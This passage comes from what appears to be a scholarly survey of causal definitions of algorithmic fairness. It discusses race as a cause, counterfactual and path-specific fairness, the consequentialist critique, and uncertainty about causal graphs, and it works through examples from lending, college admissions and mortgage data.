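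Kohler-Hausmann worries that changing one trait in the bundle that makes up race may change the bundle itself. If experimenters flooded a city's employers with applications from Jamals, employers might revise their ideas about who is called Jamal. Mossé and colleagues answer that most audits are too small for this to matter, though a sweeping policy change might be large enough. Weinberger objects that the bundle view does not explain why replacing Greg with Jamal tests for racial discrimination but replacing Greg with Craig does not, although both swap a name.

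His own explanation is that the name is a *signal* of race, which he compares to the label on a painting. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original, but a dealer could test whether authenticity affects the price of art by listing an original as a forgery and seeing what buyers offer. Although the value of authenticity is a social convention, authenticity is not the same as the label. More generally, a category C affects an outcome Y through a signal S. The experimenter sets S to the value it would have had if C had been different, which measures the effect of C through that signal.

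The method works only if the signal reliably tracks the category. Bertrand and Mullainathan picked names for their résumé experiment from birth records and then surveyed people about them. They left out names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were more common among Black Americans but which respondents did not read as Black. Sometimes the signal disappears naturally, as in a study that compared drivers whom police stopped by day with those they stopped after dark, when officers can hardly see who is driving.

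Weinberger rejects the third premise, because a category can be socially constructed without consisting of its signals. He concedes that tests of this kind shed little light on what race is, or on why discriminating by race is worse than discriminating by freckles. He also agrees with Kohler-Hausmann about cases like *Bostock*. If an employer fires a man for being married to a man, a woman married to a man would have kept the job, but a woman married to a woman would not. The right comparison depends on whether sexual orientation belongs to the social category of sex, and on why the law protects people from sex discrimination. He acknowledges the awkward consequence that, on his account, an employer who turns down a white applicant mistakenly believed to be Black has arguably not discriminated by race.

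Mossé and colleagues object that Weinberger has to treat every troublesome feature as a signal, which is easy to accept for a name on a form but harder for poverty or low social status. If all of these are signals, race consists of little more than appearance and ancestry, and he has rejected the thick view instead of accommodating it. They think replacing race with perceived race only postpones the problem, because if schooling is part of race, then beliefs about schooling are part of perceiving race.

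### Red, crimson and the pecking bird

Mossé and colleagues accept the third premise but reject the numbered argument's unstated assumption that race and its constituents must appear in the same causal model.

They explain this with a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. When it pecks at a crimson object, we can correctly say that it did so because the object was crimson or because the object was red. A detailed model has a variable for the shade, which can be crimson, scarlet, cyan or turquoise. A simpler model has a variable for the colour, which can be red or blue. Putting both variables into one model would violate modularity, because nobody can turn a red object blue while it stays crimson. Keeping them in separate models avoids this problem.

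An *alignment* is a function that translates values in the detailed model into values in the simpler one, in this case crimson and scarlet into red, and cyan and turquoise into blue. The alignment is *causally consistent* if intervening and then translating gives the same result as translating and then intervening. If we repaint a crimson object cyan in the detailed model, the bird stops pecking. It also stops if we make the corresponding change from red to blue in the simpler model. The results match for every pair of shades, so "red" can count as a cause. They would not match if the bird pecked only at crimson. Turning a blue object red would then start the pecking if the new shade were crimson but not if it were scarlet, so the change would have no single result in the simpler model.

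For race, the detailed model contains details such as appearance, ancestry, name and schooling, and a theory of race supplies the alignment. Intervening on race means changing enough of these details that the alignment maps them to a different race. Names and race are then inseparable, as the objection says, but this is no more of a problem than the link between crimson and red.

An alignment for race is harder to show to be consistent. Replacing Harvard with Howard on a résumé may have a different effect from replacing Greg with Jamal. Suppose that three such changes lower an applicant's score by 1, 2 and 9 points. The average is 4, which describes none of them. Mossé and colleagues therefore suggest a weaker condition, that the average be very close to almost all of the separate effects. They leave open whether any plausible theory of race would meet even this condition across many settings,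 which they regard as a largely empirical question.

Mossé and colleagues also concede much of Hu's point about moral judgement. An experiment might send a man and a woman to job interviews with the same résumé and answers, both wearing skirts and make-up. The experimenters might claim that only gender differs. A critic could answer that the woman follows a norm that the man breaks, so he should have worn a suit. On Mossé and colleagues' account, the experimenters can agree that clothing is part of gender and still choose skirts, if they want to know how employers treat men who don't conform. But they have to argue that these two applicants deserve similar treatment. To conclude that there is *no* discrimination, they would have to test every morally relevant comparison.

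Swapping names cannot answer a second causal question, which is how people would be treated if social norms were different. Oona, for example, is a child whose parents won't let her watch *Game of Thrones*. We can ask whether they would let her if she were an adult, or if society had different norms about childhood. Mossé and colleagues call the racial versions of these questions *attribute discrimination* and *norm discrimination*. They suggest that critics who want constitutive explanations are really asking about norm discrimination. In their framework, changing the norms means changing the alignment itself, since race would then consist of different things.

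### Effects that do not hold all else equal

Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, denies that an effect of race requires holding all else equal, an assumption he thinks Sen and Wasow share with their critics. He begins with a study of French employers that compared a Muslim and a Christian job applicant, both of Senegalese origin, to isolate religion. The public debate in France is mostly about Muslims of North African origin and Christians of European origin, and the study included neither group.

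Let z be 1 or 0 for the two races, let v stand for the other features in a file, and let Y(z, v) be the average response if every decision-maker received that file. Leavitt defines a family of effects with these at its two extremes:

- all-else-equal effect = Σ_v [Y(1, v) − Y(0, v)] × ρ(v)
- within-race effect = Σ_v Y(1, v) × q₁(v) − Σ_v Y(0, v) × q₀(v)

The all-else-equal effect compares files that differ only in race, then averages over the other features using the same weights, ρ, for both races. The within-race effect uses separate weights for each race, q₁ and q₀, which can reflect how common each set of features is in that group. Mixed effects hold some features fixed and let the others vary.

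Leavitt counts all of these as causal, because each compares how the same decision-makers would respond to different files. An experiment avoids confounding if it assigns files to decision-makers at random, even if race is related to other features within the files. He thinks researchers confuse random assignment with making race unrelated to those features, and so end up with the all-else-equal effect without having chosen it. In a review he cites of one common type of experiment, 88% of articles made every value of every feature equally likely, and fewer than 4% gave a theoretical reason in the main text for the probabilities they used.

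Leavitt's own example reanalyses a 2024 experiment by Zárate and colleagues. Hispanic adults in the United States heard a campaign speech by a politician called either Josh Martin, described in the text as white, or Josué Martínez, described as Latino. The speech was either entirely in English or included two sentences of Spanish, in an American or a native accent. One actor recorded every version. Respondents then rated the candidate on a scale from 0 to 1. Leavitt based the weights on the accents of 126 real candidates for the House of Representatives who had advertised in Spanish.

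| | American accent | Native accent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating of the Anglo candidate | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Rating of the Hispanic candidate | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Share of real Anglo candidates | 96% | 4% |
| Share of real Hispanic candidates | 17% | 83% |

With the accent held fixed, the difference between the candidates' ratings (the all-else-equal effect) is −0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.03, so there is no sign that voters prefer a candidate of their own ethnicity. For the within-race effect, the Hispanic candidate's weighted average rating is 0.17 × 0.49 + 0.83 × 0.62 = 0.60, and the Anglo candidate's is 0.96 × 0.49 + 0.04 × 0.63 = 0.50. The difference is 0.10, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.15, which Leavitt reads as a clear preference.

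Someone could fairly object that these voters prefer a native accent, whoever has it. Leavitt's reading assumes that the accent is part of being a Hispanic candidate, and the ratings cannot show whether that is right. The null result also applies only to the speeches with some Spanish in them. When the speech was entirely in English, respondents rated a candidate they perceived as Hispanic 0.14 higher than one they perceived as white, even though the recordings were the same.

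The experiment also gives Hu and Kohler-Hausmann some support. Although the text explicitly stated each candidate's race, 35% of respondents took the Anglo candidate to be Hispanic when he spoke Spanish with a native accent, compared with 8% when he spoke only English. Similarly, 35% took the Hispanic candidate to be white when he spoke Spanish with an American accent, compared with 6% when he spoke English. Respondents' perception of a candidate's race evidently depended on other things they noticed about him.

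Leavitt does not say which effect measures discrimination, and he agrees that the choice is often a moral one. Unlike Hu, however, he holds that once researchers have chosen an effect, whether the data support their estimate is not a moral question. His approach also assumes that descent, real or presumed, determines a person's race, so that a white person arrested in a mostly Black neighbourhood is unusual but still white. Without this assumption, which a determined opponent might reject, researchers could not pair either race with any set of features.

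### Leaving race as it is

*A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich, 2024) uses *backtracking* counterfactuals instead of changing race. These leave every equation in the causal model unchanged, so they do not require modularity. The analyst supposes a different outcome and asks which background conditions could have led to it.

Suppose an employer offers a job to anyone who belongs to the majority group or has the right qualifications, and half of each group is qualified. We keep everyone's group as it is and ask what would explain an offer. Everyone in the majority group gets an offer, qualified or not, so only half of those with offers are qualified. Minority applicants must be qualified to get an offer, so all of those with offers are qualified.

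Bynum and colleagues turn this into a criterion. The analyst first chooses an *opportunity set*, the changeable features that represent a person's opportunity to get an outcome. The model is fair to an individual if, for each outcome, the values of those features that would go with it have the same distribution for that person as for the whole population. A second measure, *effort*, is how far a person's features would have to change to get a different outcome.

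In a simulation with two age groups, one of which tended to score better on one qualification, no model met the criterion. Even a model that made offers at random failed, because random offers go to typical members of each group, and those members had different qualifications. The same happened with records of 5,000 law students when the opportunity set included their entrance test scores. A model can therefore fail the criterion because of an unfairness that arose before anyone applied and that no change to the model would remove. If the analyst decides that the difference in a qualification is acceptable and removes that qualification from the opportunity set, a model can pass easily.

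This moral choice is a concession to Hu. The approach also leaves the original question unanswered, because backtracking can show that minority applicants have fewer ways to get an offer, but not whether the employer rejected a particular person because of race. It still needs a causal model too, since someone has to supply the equations and the background factors.

### What changes for an auditor

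An auditor can change one input field of a trained model without changing the others, whether or not race itself can be changed alone. Any name can be tested with any postcode, and the claim that a program gave a résumé a lower score with the name Jamal does not depend on a theory of race. The objection applies when the auditor calls this difference the effect of race.

Mossé and colleagues' consistency condition suggests a way to check that description. The auditor can change the name, the college and the neighbourhood in separate runs. If the changes have about the same effect, the auditor can reasonably speak of an effect of race on that model's decisions. If they don't, a single figure would mislead, and the auditor should report each effect separately.

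Leavitt's family of effects is also easy to calculate for a model. One example is the earlier lender's model with the 20-point gap, which considered each applicant's group, job and age.

| What the auditor holds fixed | Group 1's advantage |
| --- | --- |
| Jobs and ages (all else equal) | 0.10 |
| Jobs only | 0.12 |
| Ages only | 0.18 |
| Neither (within-race) | 0.20 |

The last figure is the observed gap in approval rates. The two are equal whenever the auditor uses the real applicants' features as weights and includes every feature that the model takes as input. The other lender, which approved everyone with a stable job and nobody else, has an all-else-equal effect of zero and the same within-race effect of 0.20. An auditor who reported only the within-race effect could not tell the two lenders apart, and one who reported only the all-else-equal effect would clear this lender even if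 the complaint were about its reliance on jobs. It seems best to report both effects, along with any mixed effect that the auditor is prepared to defend.

Some combinations of features almost never occur among real applicants. A program will still score them, but those scores are weak evidence of how it treats people, so auditors should check how common their test cases are.

Kasirzadeh and Smart list questions for anyone who uses such counterfactuals: which theory of race the designers have adopted, whom they consulted about it, what justifies keeping almost everything else about a person fixed, and what gets lost when race becomes a variable. Auditors can sometimes draw on an existing standard to answer them. In an influential report on American health care, the Institute of Medicine excluded differences due to patients' clinical needs and preferences from its definition of a racial disparity.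 Researchers who follow this definition hold health fixed when they compare the treatment of Black and white patients, but let income vary, because under the definition a lower income does not justify worse care.

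## The case for judging a model by its consequences

A fourth position judges a decision rule by what happens to people afterwards, whereas researchers who trace causal paths or run résumé experiments judge it by how it responds to race or sex. On this view, a college or a lender should pick the rule with the best results. Proponents argue that a causal definition of fairness can leave everyone worse off, including the group it should protect. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) make this case at length in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*. They treat fairness as a policy goal that designers must weigh against others, and they think formal definitions are poor tools for doing so.

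Corbett-Davies and colleagues' easiest example is diabetes screening. A blood test helps people who have the disease and is a nuisance to people who don't. There are enough tests for everyone, so a doctor should test anyone whose risk is high enough. The paper cites researchers who argue that risk estimates are more accurate if they take race into account. If so, removing the direct effect of race from the estimates means testing some people needlessly and missing others who are ill.

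College admissions are harder because places are limited and people disagree about what they want from a class. Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, use consequentialism (roughly, the view that only outcomes matter) to criticise the usual fairness definitions. But they concede that consequentialism may not give a workable way to choose, because outcomes are uncertain, people value them differently, and someone has to weigh one person's gains against another's losses.

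### Five definitions and one theorem

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, avoid part of this problem with a theorem that requires little agreement about values. They consider five causal definitions of fairness, which in the case of admissions come to this:

| Definition | What the college must ensure | Imagined change |
| --- | --- | --- |
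| Counterfactual equalized odds | Equal admission rates across races among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and also among those who would not | The decision |
| Conditional principal fairness | Equal rates among applicants who match on chosen features, on whether they would graduate if admitted and on whether they would graduate if rejected | The decision |
| Counterfactual predictive parity | Among rejected applicants, the same share in each race would have graduated if admitted | The decision |
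| Counterfactual fairness | Each applicant's chance would be the same had their race been different | Race |
| Path-specific fairness | The same, with race changed along chosen paths only | Race |

One policy *strongly Pareto dominates* another if it stays within the same number of places and every decision-maker in some family prefers it. In the main example, the family contains everyone who values an applicant with known features x at

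u(x) = P(graduates if admitted | x) + λ × (1 if the applicant is in the target group, otherwise 0),

where λ is zero or more and measures how much the decision-maker cares about diversity. If λ is 1/4, four extra students from the target group are worth one extra graduate. Members of the family can disagree about λ, but they all rank applicants from the same group in the same order.

If a college rejects one applicant and admits a weaker one from the same group, swapping them would improve the outcome under every utility function being considered. The best policies therefore set one cutoff for each group and admit everyone above it.

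According to the theorem, for almost every distribution of applicants and outcomes, some other policy strongly dominates any policy that satisfies counterfactual equalized odds, conditional principal fairness or path-specific fairness (which includes counterfactual fairness). Counterfactual predictive parity is less demanding, and a policy that satisfies it can sometimes be among the best. But Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that such policies are also dominated in one common situation, where the target group has a lower average chance of graduating and the chances within each group follow a beta distribution.

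"Almost every" has a technical meaning here. If there are finitely many combinations of features and outcomes, a distribution is a list of probabilities that add up to 1, and we can picture it as a point in a solid shape. The exceptions to the theorem have zero volume in that shape, just as the exact centre of a dartboard has zero area. (The paper uses a generalisation of this idea for infinitely many combinations.)

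The exceptions are so rare because a college with two groups has only two cutoffs to adjust. The college must fill its available places, so choosing one cutoff determines the other. Counterfactual equalized odds then requires equal admission rates across the groups among applicants who would graduate, which fixes both cutoffs. It also requires equal rates among applicants who would not graduate, but with both cutoffs fixed, those rates could match only by chance, and a slight change in the applicant pool would make them differ.

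The theorem doesn't establish how much better the alternative is, and the improvement could be tiny. Exceptions may also be realistic even though they have zero volume, because the world's causal structure isn't chosen at random.

### The college that has to hold a lottery

The loss is large in the paper's admissions example. Nilforoshan and colleagues imagine 100,000 applicants, a third of them in the target group, for a college with room for half. Race affects educational opportunity, which affects academic preparation, and opportunity and preparation both affect test scores. Preparation and admission affect whether someone graduates. The college sees only race and test scores.

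They set λ to 1/4 and calculated the best policy that each definition allows. In every case, another policy produced both more graduates and more students from the target group. Counterfactual fairness did especially badly because it allowed only a lottery, in which every applicant has a 50% chance whatever their score. The same happened under a path-specific rule that blocked only the path from race through opportunity directly to the test score.

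Suppose the applicants with the best chance of admission have a 90% chance. Counterfactual fairness requires their average chance to be 90% too in the world where their race is different. They might have any test score in that world, since their actual score doesn't determine what it would have been. If nobody has more than a 90% chance, the average can be 90% only if every score in the other group gets 90%. By the same argument applied to the other group, everyone in the first group must also have a 90% chance. So all applicants must have the same chance, and since there are places for half of them, that chance is 50%.

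The lottery admits about 16,700 students from the target group. A rough calculation from the published equations suggests that about 31,000 of the 50,000 students admitted would graduate. If the college instead admitted the top-scoring half of each group, it would take as many students from the target group and have roughly 38,000 graduates. Lowering the target group's cutoff slightly would then admit more of its students than the lottery does and still produce more graduates.

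If the college also knew applicants' ages, it could choose by age, as a counterfactually fair lender could, but it still could not use their test scores.

Nilforoshan and colleagues mention an exception. If race changed everyone's score by the same number of points, the college could set cutoffs that many points apart and be counterfactually fair. They expect real effects to vary more than this. However, their own example is close to the exception. Its test score is

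score = 50 + 4E + 4M + EM + 7U,

where E is opportunity, M is preparation and U is luck. Without the EM term, belonging to the target group would lower everyone's score by exactly 8 points. The college could then admit the top half of each group, with cutoffs 8 points apart, and satisfy counterfactual fairness perfectly. With the EM term, the drop averages 9 points and has a standard deviation of about 2. This modest variation is enough to rule out everything except the lottery.

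The lottery therefore results from demanding exact equality for every applicant. Corbett-Davies and colleagues say their critique also applies in spirit to approximate constraints. They may be right that a nearly fair policy would still be dominated, but it could be much better than a lottery. Kusner and colleagues' third-level law-school model also assumed constant shifts, so the lottery result does not apply to it. The part of the main theorem about path-specific fairness does not apply to it either, because that part in effect requires that a person's actual score leave some doubt about their counterfactual score.

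The better policies also face a legal obstacle, because they may need a different cutoff for each race. In 2023, as Corbett-Davies and colleagues note, the US Supreme Court barred colleges from explicitly considering race in admissions, though colleges may still consider what applicants say about how race affected their lives. The theorem also doesn't cover decision-makers who think separate cutoffs are wrong in themselves, so they need not prefer the better policies.

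### Whether counterfactual fairness is just equal rates

Admitting the top half of each group satisfies demographic parity, because both groups then have the same admission rate. If Rosenblatt and co-author R. Teal Witter are right that counterfactual fairness is little more than demographic parity, a college can compare admission rates instead of building a causal model.

The first half of their argument is that a counterfactually fair predictor relies on background factors that the protected attribute does not affect. They assume that these factors are statistically independent of the attribute, so predictions based on them must have the same distribution in each group. This reasoning is sound under that assumption. Bhadane and colleagues prove the same result for the Berkeley admissions data when sex and the other variables have no hidden common cause.

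For the other half, Rosenblatt and Witter start with any predictor that satisfies parity and declare its output to be the background factor. The prediction then depends only on that factor, so it counts as counterfactually fair. They acknowledge that such a predictor can fail counterfactual fairness in a causal model specified by someone else, but in their setting they are free to build their own.

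Ricardo Silva, who co-wrote the original paper on counterfactual fairness, objects in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that calling a number a background factor does not make it a cause. He gives a counterexample in which a college measures how many standard deviations each applicant's score lies above or below their group's average. If scores follow a bell curve in both groups, these adjusted scores have the same distribution in each group, so parity holds.

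Suppose an applicant scores one standard deviation above her group's average. If the correlation between people's actual scores and the scores they would have had in the other group is 1, she would also have scored one standard deviation above average in that group. If the correlation is 0.5, she would on average have scored only half a standard deviation above, so the model's prediction for her would probably have changed. We can observe only one of the two scores for each person, so no experiment can measure the correlation.

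Counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity under two assumptions:

- The attribute shares no cause with the other features, and no selection into the data links them.
- The fairness requirement covers every path from the attribute to the prediction, so there are no exceptions for justified paths.

The reverse holds for a single feature, such as a test score, if we add two more:

- Everyone would have had the same rank in the other group as in their own.
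- Predictions rise with the feature in both groups. (The earlier lender who approved the best half of one group and the worst half of the other breaks this condition.)

Silva calls the result uninteresting because it follows entirely from strong causal assumptions. The admissions example supports him. Admitting the top half of each group gives equal admission rates whether or not the equation for test scores includes the EM term, but it is counterfactually fair only without that term. Admission rates alone therefore can't show whether the selection is counterfactually fair. Still, Rosenblatt and Witter have a practical point that in studies that assume all four conditions, a simple adjustment to each group's scores gives the same result as the causal method.

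### What removing each path costs

Defenders of path-specific methods can reply that a designer rarely has to remove every effect of race or sex, and that keeping the justified paths reduces the accuracy lost in making a model fair. In *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2024) remove one effect at a time and measure how much the gap between the groups shrinks and how much the model's error grows. They call the increase in error the *path-specific excess loss*.

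A made-up pay formula shows how this works. Let X be 1 for men and 0 for women, with equal numbers of each. Let experience be 2X plus individual differences with a variance of 3, and let pay be 2X + experience + noise, where the noise has a variance of 4. Each predictor in the table can also include a constant.

| What the predictor uses | Gap in predicted pay | Mean squared error |
| --- | --- | --- |
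| Sex and experience | 4 | 4 |
| Experience only (direct effect removed) | 2 | 5 |
| Neither (direct and indirect effects removed) | 0 | 11 |
| Experience relative to the average for one's sex | 0 | 8 |

Removing the direct effect halves the gap and adds 1 to the error. Removing the indirect effect as well closes the rest of the gap but adds another 6. An employer who thinks experience is a fair basis for pay can avoid that larger increase in error.

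The last row of the table is counterfactually fair, and it removes the gap with a smaller error. Plečko and Bareinboim's definition excludes it because its direct and indirect effects cancel instead of each being zero. How much error fairness adds therefore depends on the definition of fairness as well as on the paths.

The accuracy lost by removing a path also depends on which others the designer has already removed, so Plečko and Bareinboim average over all six orders of removing the direct, indirect and spurious effects. They applied the method to American census records from 2018, imagining a government that wants a tool to set salaries for new employees. Removing the indirect effect of sex reduced accuracy the most. Removing the direct effect narrowed the pay gap the most for each unit of added error, so the imagined government removes only the direct effect.

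Plečko and Bareinboim also analysed records from COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen person who reoffends than to one who does not. Removing the indirect effect of race reduced AUROC by about 12% and removing the spurious effect reduced it by about 6%, while removing the direct effect barely lowered it. The gap between white and non-white defendants fell by 5% without the indirect effect and by 3% without the spurious one. They conclude that fairness and accuracy are almost always in tension.

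However, a more accurate model doesn't necessarily have better consequences. If employers underpaid women in 2018, some of the "loss" in the census example comes from not reproducing that underpayment, as with the law-school grades. Silva also warns against predicting a biased outcome without correcting for the bias. Consequentialists therefore can't treat these figures as a measure of the harm fairness does, and their own calculations have the same problem if the outcome they maximise is biased.

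Blocking only some causal paths doesn't always help either. In Nilforoshan and colleagues' example, a college had to admit applicants by lottery even when it blocked a single path, because it could not separate that path's effect on test scores from the effect of preparation. If it had blocked only the direct effect of race instead, it could have ranked applicants by test score.

### Why consequences need causal models too

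Even when a restriction on decisions is harmful, looking for the causes of a disparity can still be useful. Suk (2026), in *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research*, agrees with the consequentialists that equity ultimately concerns outcomes, but argues that judging whether a policy achieves it requires understanding what drives the disparities. Suk adds that choosing to reduce gaps is itself a value judgement.

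Outcomes for whole groups can also hide unequal treatment. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, proposes a test for biases that cancel out in the overall rates. The test splits each prediction into the contributions of its inputs, then trains a second model to predict people's group from those contributions. If the second model does better than chance, the first is treating the groups differently. A consequentialist who counted only group totals would miss the individuals who lose out.

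Silva also distinguishes predictions from decisions. A college can apply counterfactual fairness to its forecast of each applicant's grades, then use other rules to decide whom to admit, such as a minimum intake of poorer students. Nilforoshan and colleagues' theorem is about applying the constraint to the final decision. It therefore doesn't count against counterfactual fairness as a standard for forecasts, but it still applies to a college that also wants its final decisions to be counterfactually fair.

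Nilforoshan and colleagues themselves say that choosing policies by their results "inherently demands causal reasoning". A college knows what happened to the students it admitted, but it also has to estimate how those it rejected would have done. That requires intervening on admission, which is much easier than intervening on race, and this is probably the consequentialists' greatest practical advantage. The college could, for example, admit some borderline applicants at random and see who graduates.

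The case for judging a model by its consequences is weaker when those consequences take years to appear. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) defines a fair policy as one that would lead to the same expected long-run gain in qualifications for two groups. The definition compares what would happen under do(policy, group 1) and do(policy, group 0). This requires intervening on group membership as well as the policy, which brings back the objection that nobody can change race or sex alone.

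Designers can also trade some fairness for better results. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) measures fairness by the average benefit or harm to people in each group. A designer might try to equalise those averages or maximise the worse-off group's average. The paper proves which decision rules are best for the decision-maker at every level of fairness. This approach avoids the all-or-nothing constraints in Nilforoshan and colleagues' theorem, but someone still has to choose the level.

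A loan can hurt the person it is supposed to help. In one of Silva's examples, a business owner is more likely to default because local customers are prejudiced against the owner's ethnic group. A counterfactually fair model would not penalize the applicant for this prejudice, but the applicant could still default, and a bank might refuse the loan to spare them the debt. Silva suggests using an ordinary forecast to screen out extreme cases and counterfactually fair scores to rank the rest. He adds that the bank is assuming the borrower must bear most of the cost of failure, and that public funds or tax incentives for lenders could change this.

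## Whether the causal graph can be known well enough

The positions described so far differ first on how far a causal graph can be trusted. Researchers who split a disparity into paths have to draw one, and their conclusions can change when an arrow in it changes, even if the data stay the same.

For example, the original analysis of the lender with the 20-point gap treated a stable job as an effect of group membership, which would be right if employers turned away members of group 0. Suppose instead that the groups are two religions, each practised in its own region, and that region 1 has an older population and more secure employers. Someone who converted would keep the same job. Job stability then belongs with age among the background variables, and its contribution moves from the indirect effect to the spurious effect.

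| | Jobs as an effect of group | Jobs as background |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct effect | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Indirect effect | 0.08 | 0 |
| Spurious effect | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Total causal effect | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Observed gap | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The lender's records fit both stories equally well, but a lender that wants to be counterfactually fair has to stop considering jobs if the first story is true and can keep considering them if the second is.

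The direct effect is the same in both columns because it depends only on the lender's formula, and the two stories differ only about the applicants' lives.

### What data can reveal about the arrows

*Causal discovery* programs try to infer a graph from data by testing which variables are independent of each other. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2026) explains why this usually leaves the direction of some arrows undecided. Suppose A and C are related, but the relation disappears among cases with the same value of B. The graphs A → B → C, A ← B ← C and A ← B → C all predict this pattern, so the program can only report that B is connected to both. It can rule out A → B ← C, which predicts that A and C are unrelated until we hold B fixed.

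Outside knowledge can settle some of the remaining parts of the graph. For example, nothing in a loan file changes an applicant's age, so no arrow should run from another variable in the file to age. But people rarely know enough to draw the whole graph, and ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ directed graphs without cycles.

Valério and colleagues audit a model against many causal graphs at once. They run a discovery program on repeated resamples of the data, collect every graph that fits, and compute each person's counterfactual features under each one. They then report how many of the model's decisions would switch, with an interval that reflects the differences among the graphs. In a simulation with 1,000 people, the program produced 327 candidate graphs without outside knowledge. Adding the assumption that nothing else in the data affects the protected attribute cut this to 109, and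 a simple model's scores then varied far less from graph to graph.

The simulation also shows a limit of the method. When the team excluded the arrow from the protected attribute to one of the two features, fewer decisions switched, and the interval was still narrow. A narrow interval means that the graphs the analyst allowed give similar results, which can happen even if the analyst has ruled out the correct graph.

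### Effects that the data cannot determine

An effect is *unidentified* if two causal models fit the same data and assumptions but give different values for it. The most familiar reason is unmeasured confounding, which was the basis of Kruskal's objection to the Berkeley analysis.

An effect can be unidentified even when the analyst has measured everything relevant. This happens when the attribute affects something that affects both the mediator and the outcome. Suppose a new lender approves only applicants who have both a school qualification and a stable job. In group 0, 40% have the qualification, and in group 1, 60% do. Of those with the qualification, 80% have stable jobs, compared with 20% of those without it. The lender therefore approves 32% of group 0 and 48% of group 1.

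How much of the 16-point gap runs through jobs? To find the natural indirect effect, we need the approval rate of people who have the schooling they would have had in group 1 but the jobs they would have had in group 0. That rate is

0.8 × P(qualified in either group) + 0.2 × P(qualified only in group 1),

where "in either group" means that the person would get the qualification whichever group they belonged to. If everyone who would qualify in group 0 would also qualify in group 1, the rate is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.36, and jobs account for 0.48 − 0.36 = 12 points. If nobody would qualify in both, it is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, and jobs account for 36 points. The second case is far-fetched, but the records fit it just as well, because each person grows up in only one group.

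Ignoring the qualification would leave it as a confounder of jobs and approval, while holding it fixed would remove part of the effect of group. The analyst can treat qualifications and jobs as a single mediator, as the standard fairness model allows, but then cannot tell how much of the effect passes through jobs alone. According to *Causal mediation approaches for understanding pathways to inequalities and policy entry points*, this problem arises "almost always" in research on health inequalities, because social circumstances affect nearly everything else about a person's life.

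*Interventional* direct and indirect effects avoid the question of what one person would have been like in two groups. Instead of giving people the job they personally would have had, the analyst imagines giving them a job status drawn at random from a group's distribution:

- direct effect = E[Y(1, M₀)] − E[Y(0, M₀)]
- indirect effect = E[Y(1, M₁)] − E[Y(1, M₀)]

Y(x, m) is the outcome for someone in group x with mediator value m, and M₀ and M₁ are random draws from the mediator values in groups 0 and 1. If there are background variables, the draws come from people with the same background. In the example, 44% of group 0 and 56% of group 1 have stable jobs. The direct effect, which here includes the path through qualifications, is (0.6 − 0.4) × 0.44 = 8.8 percentage points. The indirect effect is 0.6 × (0.56 − 0.44) = 7.2 percentage points, and both effects are calculated from ordinary group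 frequencies.

Interventional indirect effects measure something different from natural indirect effects. *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (Miles, 2022) proves that the interventional indirect effect can be non-zero even if no individual has an indirect effect. Suppose group membership affects jobs only for applicants with a guarantor, and the lender looks at jobs only for applicants without one. If the records do not show who has a guarantor, random draws of jobs mix the two kinds of applicant and produce an effect through jobs that no applicant experiences. Interventional effects therefore seem better suited to judging a policy on jobs than to deciding whether a particular applicant has grounds for complaint.

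### Race and mortgage denials in New York

*Decomposing Discrimination* (Rajamanickam, 2026) applies interventional effects to 89,465 mortgage applications from New York State in 2022. Lenders turned down 17.0% of Black applicants and 9.5% of white applicants. The paper estimates that the total effect of race on the denial rate was 7.9 percentage points. It attributes 6.1 points to applicants' finances, most of all their debts relative to income, and 1.9 points to the direct effect of race (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 3.6).

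An unmeasured confounder could explain away the direct effect if it were associated with both race and denial by a risk ratio of at least 1.68. Associations of that size are not especially strong, and inherited wealth, which the data don't include, might have them.

Rajamanickam states that the method tolerates unmeasured causes of both finances and denial, but the proof does not support this. It equates the denial rate that would follow from giving applicants certain finances with the rate among applicants who already have those finances, and the two can differ if something unmeasured affects both finances and denial. Interventional effects require weaker assumptions than natural effects because they allow for confounders that the attribute affects, but the analyst still has to measure those confounders. *How Much Chronic Disease Out-of-Pocket Expenditure Runs Through Pain?*, which uses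 the same kind of effect without such measurements, describes the effect's advantage as "one of definition rather than of identification".

The paper also argues that the interventional direct effect is a lower bound on the natural direct effect if worse finances never help an applicant. The invented lender above is a counterexample. A stable job never hurts an applicant there, but the interventional direct effect is 8.8 points and the natural direct effect is at most 4 points (0.36 − 0.32).

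The mortgage data contain no credit scores. Rajamanickam inferred them from interest rates for approved loans and from lenders' stated reasons for denials, so a supposed cause of denial was partly derived from the denial itself. The data show that Black applicants had higher debts and lower incomes on average, but the division of the gap into 1.9 and 6.1 points is much less certain.

### Experts, algorithms and competing graphs

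Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms*, tested how much the choice of graph matters in medicine. They split the effect of gender on death among 299 heart failure patients into direct and indirect parts, first with a graph they drew up with a medical expert and then with one produced by a causal discovery algorithm. The indirect effect changed from −4.48% with the expert's graph to +5.03% with the discovered one, and the direct effect from −6.88% to +3.17%.

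The changes of sign are weak evidence, because both effects had standard deviations above 39% with the expert's graph, so neither estimate differs reliably from zero. The change in how the variables were sorted is clearer. Under the discovered graph, only the share of blood that the heart pumps out with each beat remained a mediator, and the other variables moved from the indirect effect to the spurious one, as jobs did in the loan example. None of the four programs that the team tried found more than 10 of the expert's 27 connections. But the expert's graph is not a reliable standard, since it reflects one person's judgement and the medical literature, and it contains loops that the method does not allow.

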